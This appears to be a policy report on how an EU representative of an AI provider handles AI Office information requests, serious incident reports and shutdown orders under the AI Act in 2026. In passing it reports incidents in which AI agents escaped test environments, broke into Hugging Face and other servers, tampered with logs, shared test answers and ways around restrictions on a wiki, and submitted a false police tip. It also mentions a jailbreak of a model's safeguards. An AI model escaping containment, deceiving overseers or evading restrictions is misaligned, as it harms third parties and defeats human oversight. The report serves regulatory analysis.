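The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. A vague answer from P can therefore lead to a demand for access.

The Commission demands access in a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It can ask for access through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to the model. It can also ask for source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to change the system's state during use. The implementing regulation allows it to ask for every level of access that P's own employees have. P must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, so an interface that allowed only ten queries an hour would be unlikely to comply.

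R can read the decision, note the deadline and forward it. P's engineers have to do everything else. For example, the Commission may require P to turn off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. P's security team relies on logs to notice someone stealing the weights, so it would want to discuss with the evaluators exactly which logs to turn off. R can't take part usefully in that discussion or confirm afterwards that the logging stopped.

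The Commission can appoint outside experts to test the model. When it judges their independence, it considers any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. That would count heavily against a firm that P pays as its representative.

Developers can also give access voluntarily. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, says Anthropic had earlier offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

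### The requests of August 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that before 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only engage with providers informally. Mätzler dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, which supports this date.

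In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients of the EU's information requests in the US, Europe and Asia. The questions varied between companies. Euractiv reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, and targeted those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

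Only some developers of the most advanced models received the questions on security. Virkkunen wanted to know how they would stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. She also wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission has not published a list of recipients. If only 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, as the Code of Practice's drafters assumed, the number who received these questions must be small.

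Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In his view, the requests were less simple than their title suggested, and showed that the AI Office expected providers to have already prepared. This included working out whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, writing the documentation and appointing a representative. As the founder of Prighter, he has a commercial interest in presenting the requests as demanding, but few other representatives have written about them publicly.

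### What OpenAI and Anthropic received

虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the first recipients. Its summary gives 29 August as the day the Commission sent the requests, but the article gives it as the day Virkkunen confirmed them. Euractiv had published her confirmation three days earlier. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) carried the news on 1 September, so the later dates probably show only how the news spread.

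It is also unclear which providers received requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. On 11 September the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Cornelißen notes that it had not disclosed whether either had received a formal request.

By 12 October, the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to a statement by Virkkunen reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Most likely, then, neither company was in the August round, and the AI Office sent them formal requests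 in the following weeks after trying a voluntary approach.

The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many safety incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. On 4 December it was still assessing the replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

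These two companies were dealing with the AI Office directly, and their voluntary documents were still inadequate. A representative who held only a few documents could not have done better, but dealing with the company directly does not guarantee a full answer either.

### Which questions R can answer

Most of the questions below come from the 2026 requests. The last column assumes that P has kept R's folder reasonably up to date.

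| Question | What the folder holds | What R can do |
|---|---|---|
| Has P appointed a representative and signed the Code of Practice? | The mandate and P's signature | Answer |
| Has P published its training-data summary? | A copy | Answer, after checking P's website |
| What access did outside evaluators have? | A description in the Model Report | Answer in part, and ask P to confirm |
| How many incidents have there been, and did they affect anyone in the EU? | Nothing recent | Forward |
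| Who can copy the weights, and what would stop them? | A general description of P's security | Forward |
| What has P changed since the last incident? | The safeguards as they were before | Forward |
| Could the model break out of its test environment? | A summary of test results | Arrange a call with engineers |
| Has the model's reasoning become harder to monitor? | Perhaps a paragraph | Arrange a call with engineers |

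Even when R can answer from the folder, it should first ask P whether its copy is still current.

The last two questions need a conversation because each answer determines the next question. Suppose an engineer explains that the test environment has no internet connection. The official asks whether any software inside it can reach another machine, and the engineer mentions a tool that downloads code packages. That tool may be the weak point, and a lawyer would have no reason to ask about it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped in July through a flaw in third-party software.

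Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Even with full access to the model, the AI Office could not learn why P stopped testing after two weeks, whereas the person who made that decision could quickly explain it if P let them.

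The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. R can help by scheduling them, sending the questions ahead and recording what P promised. It should not insist that every exchange go through its office.

### Ten working days

Suppose P's offices are in Singapore, six hours ahead of Brussels in early October. At 16:30 on Friday 2 October 2026, the AI Office sends R alone a request with 20 questions and a deadline of ten working days. The period runs from Monday 5 October to Friday 16 October.

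| Date in October | What happens | Working days used |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 | R opens the request, drafts six answers from the folder and e-mails the other 14 questions to P at 17:00, when it is 23:00 in Singapore | 1 |
| Tuesday 6 to Thursday 8 | R's contact looks for the people at P who know the answers | 3 |
| Friday 9 to Tuesday 13 | P's engineers write them | 3 |
| Wednesday 14 | P's lawyers check them for trade secrets and privileged advice | 1 |
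| Thursday 15 and Friday 16 | R notices that the answers and the folder name different versions of the model, asks why, gets an explanation overnight and finishes the reply | 2 |

R signs and sends the reply at 17:30 on Friday. The Commission acknowledges it on Monday 19 October, so the reply counts as one working day late. The AI Office would be very unlikely to fine P for that, but the people who knew the answers had only three of the ten days to write them.

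R used three days, and could have saved one by forwarding the letter on Friday afternoon, before sorting the questions, so that P could start on Monday. The AI Office could have saved the same day by writing to P as well as R. The two days R spent on the version numbers were worthwhile, because that work may have stopped P from giving a misleading answer. P lost another three days finding the right people, a delay it would have had even without a representative. A list of who answers which kind of question, agreed when R signs the mandate, would remove most of that delay.

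Follow-up questions are slower. If a question goes from the AI Office to R, then to the contact, then to an engineer, and the answer returns the same way, there are six hand-overs. If each hand-over takes a working day, five questions that each depend on the previous answer take 30 working days, or six weeks. An engineer speaking directly with the AI Office could answer all five in an hour's call.

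### What P may be unable or unwilling to send

P can't refuse to answer just because the answer contains trade secrets. The implementing regulation protects trade secrets by limiting who else sees them. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can ask the company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. R can manage that timetable, but it can't tell whether a training figure is commercially sensitive or already in a published paper.

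When the Commission gives a company access to the file, it normally lets only named outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted documents, who may not share them with the company. If P also hired R as its defence lawyer, R could read documents that P is not allowed to see.

Legal privilege may protect less than P expects. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice protects a company's communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not with its in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, which seems likely, the AI Office could demand a memo about an incident by P's own general counsel. R's legal advice might be protected, but the records it keeps as representative probably would not be. That is another reason for P to get its legal advice from a firm other than R.

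Language is less of a problem for a company that works in English. The implementing regulation requires formal observations on the Commission's preliminary findings to be in an official EU language, with translations of supporting documents where necessary. It has no such rule for answers under Article 91, but officials still have to understand them. R can commission a translation of Chinese test notes, but it may not notice an error that changes a test result, such as "the model refused" becoming "the model failed".

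The law of P's home country could be a more serious obstacle. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. Whether the AI Office is such an authority is debatable, but a cautious company would ask first. China's state-secrets law is also broad, and a developer with government customers may not know in advance which records it covers. Several Chinese companies have received requests from the AI Office, so the conflict could arise soon. There seems to be no public report of any of them refusing on these grounds.

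US law can cause similar trouble. Export rules may require P to get a licence before sending controlled technical data to a foreign recipient, including R and the AI Office. If a US agency had helped P test its model on questions about nuclear weapons, the results might be classified, and P could not lawfully put them in R's folder. The US government can also restrict a model at short notice, as Cornelißen notes it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. P might need the US government's permission before opening an interface to EU officials.

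The AI Act makes no exception for foreign secrecy laws, so P could face a penalty whichever law it obeyed. P should seek any approvals it needs when it first fills R's folder, so that the documents are already in Brussels and don't have to cross the border during a ten-day deadline. R can't lift a foreign prohibition, but it can promptly tell the AI Office which answers are missing and which law P is relying on, so that officials can look for another way to get the facts.

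P might also argue that the question falls outside the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. As 虎嗅网 explains, the models that escaped in the OpenAI incident were in internal testing. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. Four lawyers in Brussels can argue this point well, provided P tells them truthfully what it was testing and whether it meant to release the model.

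### The people who read the answers

A good answer is useful only if somebody at the AI Office can assess it. Stan puts the unit that uses the new powers at 36 people, close to Pisonero Hernández's earlier figure of 40 AI safety staff out of 140 in the office. Mätzler adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The Scientific Panel provides more expertise. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and model monitoring, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. But most of the panel's members have university jobs and can't spend every day on P's answers.

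The 36 people in the AI Office's unit can read the replies, but checking them is much harder. If the office retested ten providers' models in four areas of risk, with two people spending 20 working days on each test, the work would take 1,600 working days. That is about a fifth of what the whole unit can do in a year of 220 working days. The unit could manage this once, but not every time a provider updated its model. The open letter from The Future Society and other groups that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

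The office has other ways to catch a false answer. Mätzler mentions new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model. If P reports no incidents and one of its engineers reports two, officials will know to investigate P's answer.

### Is a competent forwarder enough?

There is a good case that R need only pass questions and answers on quickly and accurately. P remains responsible for the answers and faces the fine if they are wrong. The AI Office can demand more access to the model than R could expect to get. R may also make a technical answer worse by trying to interpret it, for example by changing "we found no successful escapes in 400 attempts" to "the model cannot escape".

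The argument is weaker if "forwarding" means sending on whatever arrives without reading it. R may have to resign if an answer suggests that P is breaking the rules, so R needs to read what it sends. In the Singapore example, R compared P's answer with the folder and found a discrepancy that a busy official might have missed. With 36 people supervising the whole industry, this checking is valuable, and R can do it without access to the model.

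R can handle requests for information by forwarding them carefully, as long as P answers promptly and lets its engineers talk to officials. R should read the answers before it signs them, state which come from its own records and which from P, and tell the AI Office when P hasn't supplied something R asked for. When the AI Office requests access to the model, R can do little beyond delivering the decision and pressing P to comply before the deadline. If P refuses, R can't open the interface itself, and the AI Office has to use its powers against P.

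## Reporting a serious incident on time

The AI Office sets the questions and the deadline when it requests information, but no request prompts a serious incident report. P has to notice the incident, work out whether the law covers it and report it within days, and R may hear about it late or not at all.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires P to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, in the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024). The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

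- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, such as chatbots, but Article 55 applies to the models inside them. A model that runs as an agent, with software tools and a task to carry out, probably counts as a system for this purpose.

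The definition also requires actual harm. If an operator stops a model from cutting off a town's electricity, no serious incident has occurred. The safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls this a "near miss". P must include near misses in its reports if they seem connected to a serious incident, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself.

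It is also unclear how bad the harm must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. *AI Act incident notification*, an explainer from before the Act took effect, had already said that one threshold would be hard to apply uniformly to high-risk systems.

The theft of a model's weights isn't on the list, unless it counts as serious harm to the provider's own property, but the Code sets a deadline for reporting it. A provider that didn't want to report a theft could cite the Code's glossary, which gives the AI Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations. It could argue that a theft becomes a serious incident only when somebody uses the stolen model to cause one of the listed harms. That would be a poor argument for a company that had signed the Code and so agreed to report such thefts. This report assumes from here on that P has signed it.

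### Deadlines and contents

The Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for an initial report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

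P has ten days to report a death but only five to report a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading and authorities can warn other targets. P may also need longer to find out whether its model contributed to a death.

The Code sets its deadlines in days, not working days. A 1971 EU regulation requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. But it applies to acts of the Council and the Commission, so P shouldn't assume it extends a deadline in a voluntary code.

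The initial report must cover seven points:

- when the incident started and ended;
- what harm it did, and to whom;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- which model was involved;
- what evidence there is of the model's involvement;
- what P has done or intends to do;
- what P recommends that the authorities do.

P gives this information to the best of its knowledge and records what it doesn't yet know, so it can't delay the report because its investigation is unfinished. While the incident is unresolved, P must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after P resolves the incident. It adds a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed.

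Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the Commission's template to 4 November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests that the template should have had a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. R can state this in the covering message instead. act legal also notes the Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

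### Whose awareness starts the clock

The deadlines run from when the signatory, here P, becomes aware that its model was involved, not just that an incident has happened. On 16 July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, without knowing whose it was. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its data was affected. According to its technical report, OpenAI found evidence only on 20 July that the agents were its own. On the Code's wording, OpenAI's five days ran from 20 July.

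But P can't wait for proof, because the Code also covers cases where P suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. The rules for high-risk systems are similar (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

The Code does not specify whose awareness within P starts the reporting deadline. An engineer may learn of an incident days before the directors do. If only the directors' knowledge counted, P could postpone its deadline by keeping them uninformed, so the AI Office would probably count from when the staff responsible for handling incidents knew.

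R is not the signatory, and the Code doesn't mention a representative's knowledge. Under the Code's plain wording, R can therefore know about an incident for a week before P's deadline starts. Similarly, European data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a personal data breach once the contractor handling the data for it has told it.

There is a reasonable counterargument that what R knows counts as known to P. National laws on agency often treat what an agent learns on the job as known to the person it acts for. Article 54 also lets authorities write to R "instead of" P. If the AI Office writes to R that P's model has attacked a hospital, P can hardly claim that it knew nothing until R forwarded the letter. The argument is weaker if a stranger e-mails R, unless the mandate makes R the contact for incident reports. Until a court or the AI Office settles the point, R should act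 as if P's deadline starts when R finds out.

### Which steps need logs or engineers

| Step | What it involves | Needs logs or engineers? | What R can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing odd activity inside P, or harm outside it | Yes, for anything inside P | Pass on complaints, press reports and official letters |
| Classify | Establishing what the model did and which legal category fits | Yes for the facts, no for the law | Advise on the category once it has the facts |
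| Decide | Approval from somebody with authority at P | No, once P has the facts | Recommend reporting |
| Write | The seven points | Yes, for the chain of events and the evidence | Fill in the rest and edit |
| Send | The Commission's template and the right address | No | Send the report and keep the receipt |
| Update | New findings, then the root cause | Yes | Keep the calendar and chase P |

Sending the report is the only step R can complete alone. R can help with classification, because a lawyer is better placed than an engineer to judge whether deleting a hospital's records "infringes obligations intended to protect fundamental rights". But an engineer must first establish that P's model deleted them.

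R can also help make P's draft report more precise. According to Cornelißen, a Commission spokesman warned in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must state precisely which measures the provider intends to take. If P writes in its draft that it will "strengthen safeguards", R can ask which ones and by when.

### How long reporting took in 2026

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the Commission knew | When it became public |
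|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Before OpenAI went public | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI and DSEwiki | Before September | Reportedly weeks before 5 September | By 7 September | 4 September (researchers), 5 September (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | Unclear | No formal report by 18 September | 11 September (researchers) |
| Anthropic and the false police tip | July | About two months later | Unclear | 9 October (Anthropic) |

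During an evaluation of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before that. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, another alert led OpenAI to shut down a compromised internal service, but it resumed cyber evaluations two days later. The discovery on 20 July came 55 days after the first of these signs. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

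OpenAI moved quickly after that discovery, informing Hugging Face the same day and publishing a notice on 21 July. EU officials confirmed in a news report carried by Euronext that OpenAI had told the Commission before going public. They confirmed the same for Anthropic, which announced in late July that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests.

The known facts kept changing after the first announcement. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it had made the connection, even though outside specialists helped.

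The evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research also investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings on about 1,200 agents, some of which had tried to tamper with logs. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the incident period, so it left out the warning signs in May and June.

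DSEwiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), and used it to share test answers and ways around their restrictions. On 7 September the Commission's spokesman told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report." He would not say when it arrived, which matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks.

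Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesman's statement is better evidence, but both could be true if what OpenAI sent the Commission didn't count as a formal report under Article 55. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which duty the report fell under.

In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers revealed this on 11 September, at least 103 days later, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

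In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic included the incident in its October report on unintended actions by its models. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

### Did the developers have to report?

Lawyers disagree about what the AI Act covers, so some of these delays may not have broken any rule. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks that even the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

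But a released model also took part. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI already had reporting duties for it. OpenAI's technical report confirms that GPT-5.6 agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The Code's glossary generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. This undermines an argument OpenAI could make, that it was testing the model with reduced safeguards, in a form no customer could buy.

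The exemption for testing is also limited, since it does not cover tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but its models broke into real servers.

The case for a duty to report is weaker when only an unreleased model is involved. Recital 115 calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*), and the Code's commitment to report covers "the entire model lifecycle". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't apply to a model because it is kept in-house. But the Code is voluntary and, as Rondón found, a recital can't create a duty by itself.

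Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that providers may not have to report future ones. This seems right, because GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement brings the incident within Article 55, while a provider whose unreleased prototype had acted alone could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned their summer incidents, which suggests that the Commission takes a broad view of its own powers.

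The harm requirement causes as much difficulty as the testing exemption. The Next Web notes that nobody stole anything from DSEwiki and that no one has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline would apply. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported its worst incident but not RubyGems.

US state laws have a similar gap. LawAI finds it "far from clear" that the Hugging Face breach had to be reported under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, where three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm.

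A narrow reading fits poorly with the purpose of reporting. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as a way to create "an early warning system". If providers report only after someone has been seriously harmed, the warning comes too late for that person. But Article 3(49) requires harm, and the Commission can't remove that requirement through guidance.

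R can contribute to this debate without access to the model, provided P tells it which version was running and what happened outside P's systems. When the answer is uncertain, R should usually advise P to report, because failing to report could lead to a fine, whereas an unnecessary report means some extra work for P and perhaps some embarrassment.

### What a representative could have added

OpenAI had the logs, the weights and the engineers, but it didn't connect the break-in with its own models until nine days after the break-in began. Although R has none of those resources, it might still be able to speed up a report.

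The conclusion holds for the Hugging Face incident. Finding out about it took nine days and reporting it took about one, so R could have saved a day at most. Reading the models' transcripts wouldn't have helped R much either. Küsters notes that OpenAI's first usable clues came from monitoring its infrastructure, not from the models' written reasoning.

It doesn't hold when the provider already knows about the incident. If OpenAI's leaders did know about DSEwiki for weeks, they had the facts and had not made them public. A representative who heard about it could have asked every day whether OpenAI had sent its report, and warned that the representative might have to resign if OpenAI still didn't send it. With RubyGems, the developer and the researchers disagreed about how serious the event was. A cautious lawyer would have advised sending a short report that described the disagreement. In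 both cases, though, the representative could have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had told it about the incident.

These cases may also make developers look slower than they are. If a provider reports an incident to the AI Office on time and neither publishes it, outsiders can't count it.

### What R might hear first

In three of the four cases in the table, outsiders went public before the developer did. Hugging Face had even gone to the police before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. R is the provider's address in Europe, so European victims and officials might well contact it first. It could receive:

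- an e-mail from a hospital in Ghent whose patient records disappeared while P's model was updating them;
- a letter from a police force that has traced fraudulent messages to an account with P;
- a German newspaper's report on strange activity at a local website, which P's staff in Singapore would probably miss.

The Code requires P to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents. R could do this for European sources without access to the model. P must also help users and other outsiders report incidents by telling them where to send reports, and it could give them R's address.

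R can't tell whether a complaint is true. The hospital might have been using another company's model, or an employee might have deleted the records by accident. R should forward the original message within the hour, note when it arrived, and ask P to check its logs for that account at that time. Suppose the hospital writes on Monday 2 November and R forwards the e-mail on Friday 6 November. If the deadline is 15 days, P will think the report is due on 21 November, but an official who treats R's knowledge as P's will think it is due on 17 November.

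Victims can contact R only if they know whose model harmed them and who represents that company. Hugging Face could tell that a model had driven the attack but could not identify which one, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). The hospital would know that it was using P's model but might never find R, because P need not publish R's name.

### Weights stolen on a Friday evening

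Suppose thieves copy the weights of P's model at 19:00 in Singapore on Friday 9 October 2026. An engineer confirms the theft at 22:00, which is 16:00 in Brussels. P is now aware of the theft and must submit an initial report within five days, which on the strictest count means by 16:00 Brussels time on Wednesday 14 October. The mandate makes R responsible for sending the report. The table compares what happens if R has one e-mail contact at P with what happens if P has a duty officer who answers the phone at all hours and is authorised to approve a report.

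| Time in Brussels | One e-mail contact | Duty officer |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:00 | The engineer starts closing the thieves' way in | The engineer does the same and phones the duty officer, who phones R |
| Friday 18:00 | R's lawyers go home, unaware of the theft | R sends the officer a template with the parts it can fill in |
| Saturday 12:00 | The engineers are still investigating | The officer has added the engineers' facts and approved the report, and R sends it |
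| Monday | R's contact hears of the theft at a meeting and asks P's lawyers whether to report it | R asks for new findings |
| Tuesday 12:00 | The contact e-mails R, which replies with questions | |
| Wednesday 14:00 | R has the answers and sends a draft to Singapore, where it is 20:00 and P's lawyers have left | |
| Thursday 09:00 | R finds the lawyers' approval in its inbox and sends the report | |

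With one e-mail contact, the report goes out 137 hours after P became aware of the theft, which is 17 hours late. Having a duty officer cuts this to 20 hours, four days before the deadline. R has no access to the model in either case. In the slower case, 92 hours pass before R hears anything, and much of the remaining time is spent waiting for people in Singapore.

Saturday's report would have gaps. P might not yet know who took the weights or how long the thieves had been inside its systems, but the Code lets it record those gaps and fill them in later. The first update is due by 7 November. If P resolves the incident on 30 November, the final report is due by 29 January 2027.

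The duty officer could also send the report straight to the AI Office and inform R afterwards, which would be even faster. R would then mainly help by checking the draft and answering the AI Office's calls when it is night in Singapore. It could also help with the 72-hour data-breach notifications if the thieves also took personal data.

A shorter deadline would make the single contact a bigger problem. If P learned at the same hour on Friday that its model had permanently damaged a power grid, it would have two days to report it. The deadline, on the strictest count, would pass on Sunday afternoon, before P's contact was back at work and before R had heard about the incident.

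## Containing an incident and carrying out an order to restrict a model

Reporting an incident doesn't stop it. If a criminal is using P's model to break into hospitals, someone has to close the criminal's account, strengthen the model's safeguards or switch the model off. R can't do any of these, but it can sometimes help the people who can.

### Six ways to contain the harm

The table assumes P sells hosted access and has engineers on call. Most of its times are rough estimates, but two come from a shutdown in June 2026.

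| Action | Who can do it | How fast | What R can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | P's staff on call, or a reseller for its own customers | Minutes, once they know which account | Forward the victim's complaint, with anything that could identify the account |
| Tighten a filter | P's safeguards engineers | Hours for a crude block, two to three weeks for a newly trained filter | Pass on what European victims and officials have seen |
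| Roll back to an earlier version | P's engineers, if they kept that version ready to run | Minutes to hours | Ask whether the earlier version has the same fault |
| Cut off service to the EU | P's engineers, and any cloud platforms that sell the model | About a day | Check from Brussels that the service has stopped |
| Shut the model down | P's engineers | Less than six hours | Forward the order and check the result |
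| Withdraw the model from the market | P's managers, engineers and resellers | Days or weeks | Draft notices to customers and write to the AI Office |

The estimate of how long it takes to cut off a region is based on a case in Italy. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there within about a day of the data protection authority announcing an order against it.

The June case involved two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 17:21 Washington time on Friday 12 June and required the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. The Washington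 Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reported the block at 23:18 the same evening.

The order arrived at 23:21 on a Friday, Brussels time. If an authority sent R an equally urgent order at that hour, R might not open it until 9:00 on Monday, more than 57 hours later. Forwarding the order is R's main contribution to a shutdown, and in this case forwarding would take far longer than the shutdown itself.

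Anthropic took longer to repair the safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

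Rolling back to an earlier model would not have helped. Anthropic tested several older, less capable models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. R could ask P whether an earlier version has the same fault, but only P's engineers could find out.

R can help check a restriction because it is inside the EU. If P agrees to cut off European users, R can try to use the model from Brussels as an ordinary customer. It should try every outlet, because a model may be sold in several places. Fable 5, for example, was also available through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. R could catch a reseller that P had forgotten, but it couldn't tell whether P was still serving a large customer under a private contract.

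A shutdown also harms people who depend on the model. Cornelißen advises businesses to plan for a model becoming unavailable in the EU and to try a second provider in advance. If P tells R which European customers use the model for urgent work, R can help warn them.

### What the Commission can demand under Article 93

If P doesn't act on its own, the Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act. Under the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it may request a provider to do any of the following where "necessary and appropriate":

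- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the representative;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that doesn't comply with these requests. If P refused to show R its evaluation results, the Commission could use the first power to require P to enable R to do its job.

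The first power doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. To demand a better filter, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model first and find a serious concern. The text sets no such condition for a recall, so read literally, it would let the Commission recall a model it had never tested but not order a new filter for it. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that a recall was necessary without having tested the model.

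The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the distinction works well enough for models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also retrieves or disables what customers already have. For a hosted model the two are almost the same, because customers have nothing once P stops answering their requests.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with P. If P offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, P might promise to install a new filter within 14 days and let outside experts test it. R can arrange the meetings and draft the text, but P's engineers need to read every promise before R sends it, because a lawyer might offer a filter that nobody can bypass, which Anthropic suspects no provider can currently build.

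Providers also have a right to be heard, which the AI Act takes from the EU's general market surveillance rules. Those rules normally allow at least ten working days for comments, with an exception for urgent cases. An ordinary Article 93 measure would therefore take much longer than the June shutdown, even without a dialogue. During the first hours of an incident, the people harmed depend on P acting voluntarily.

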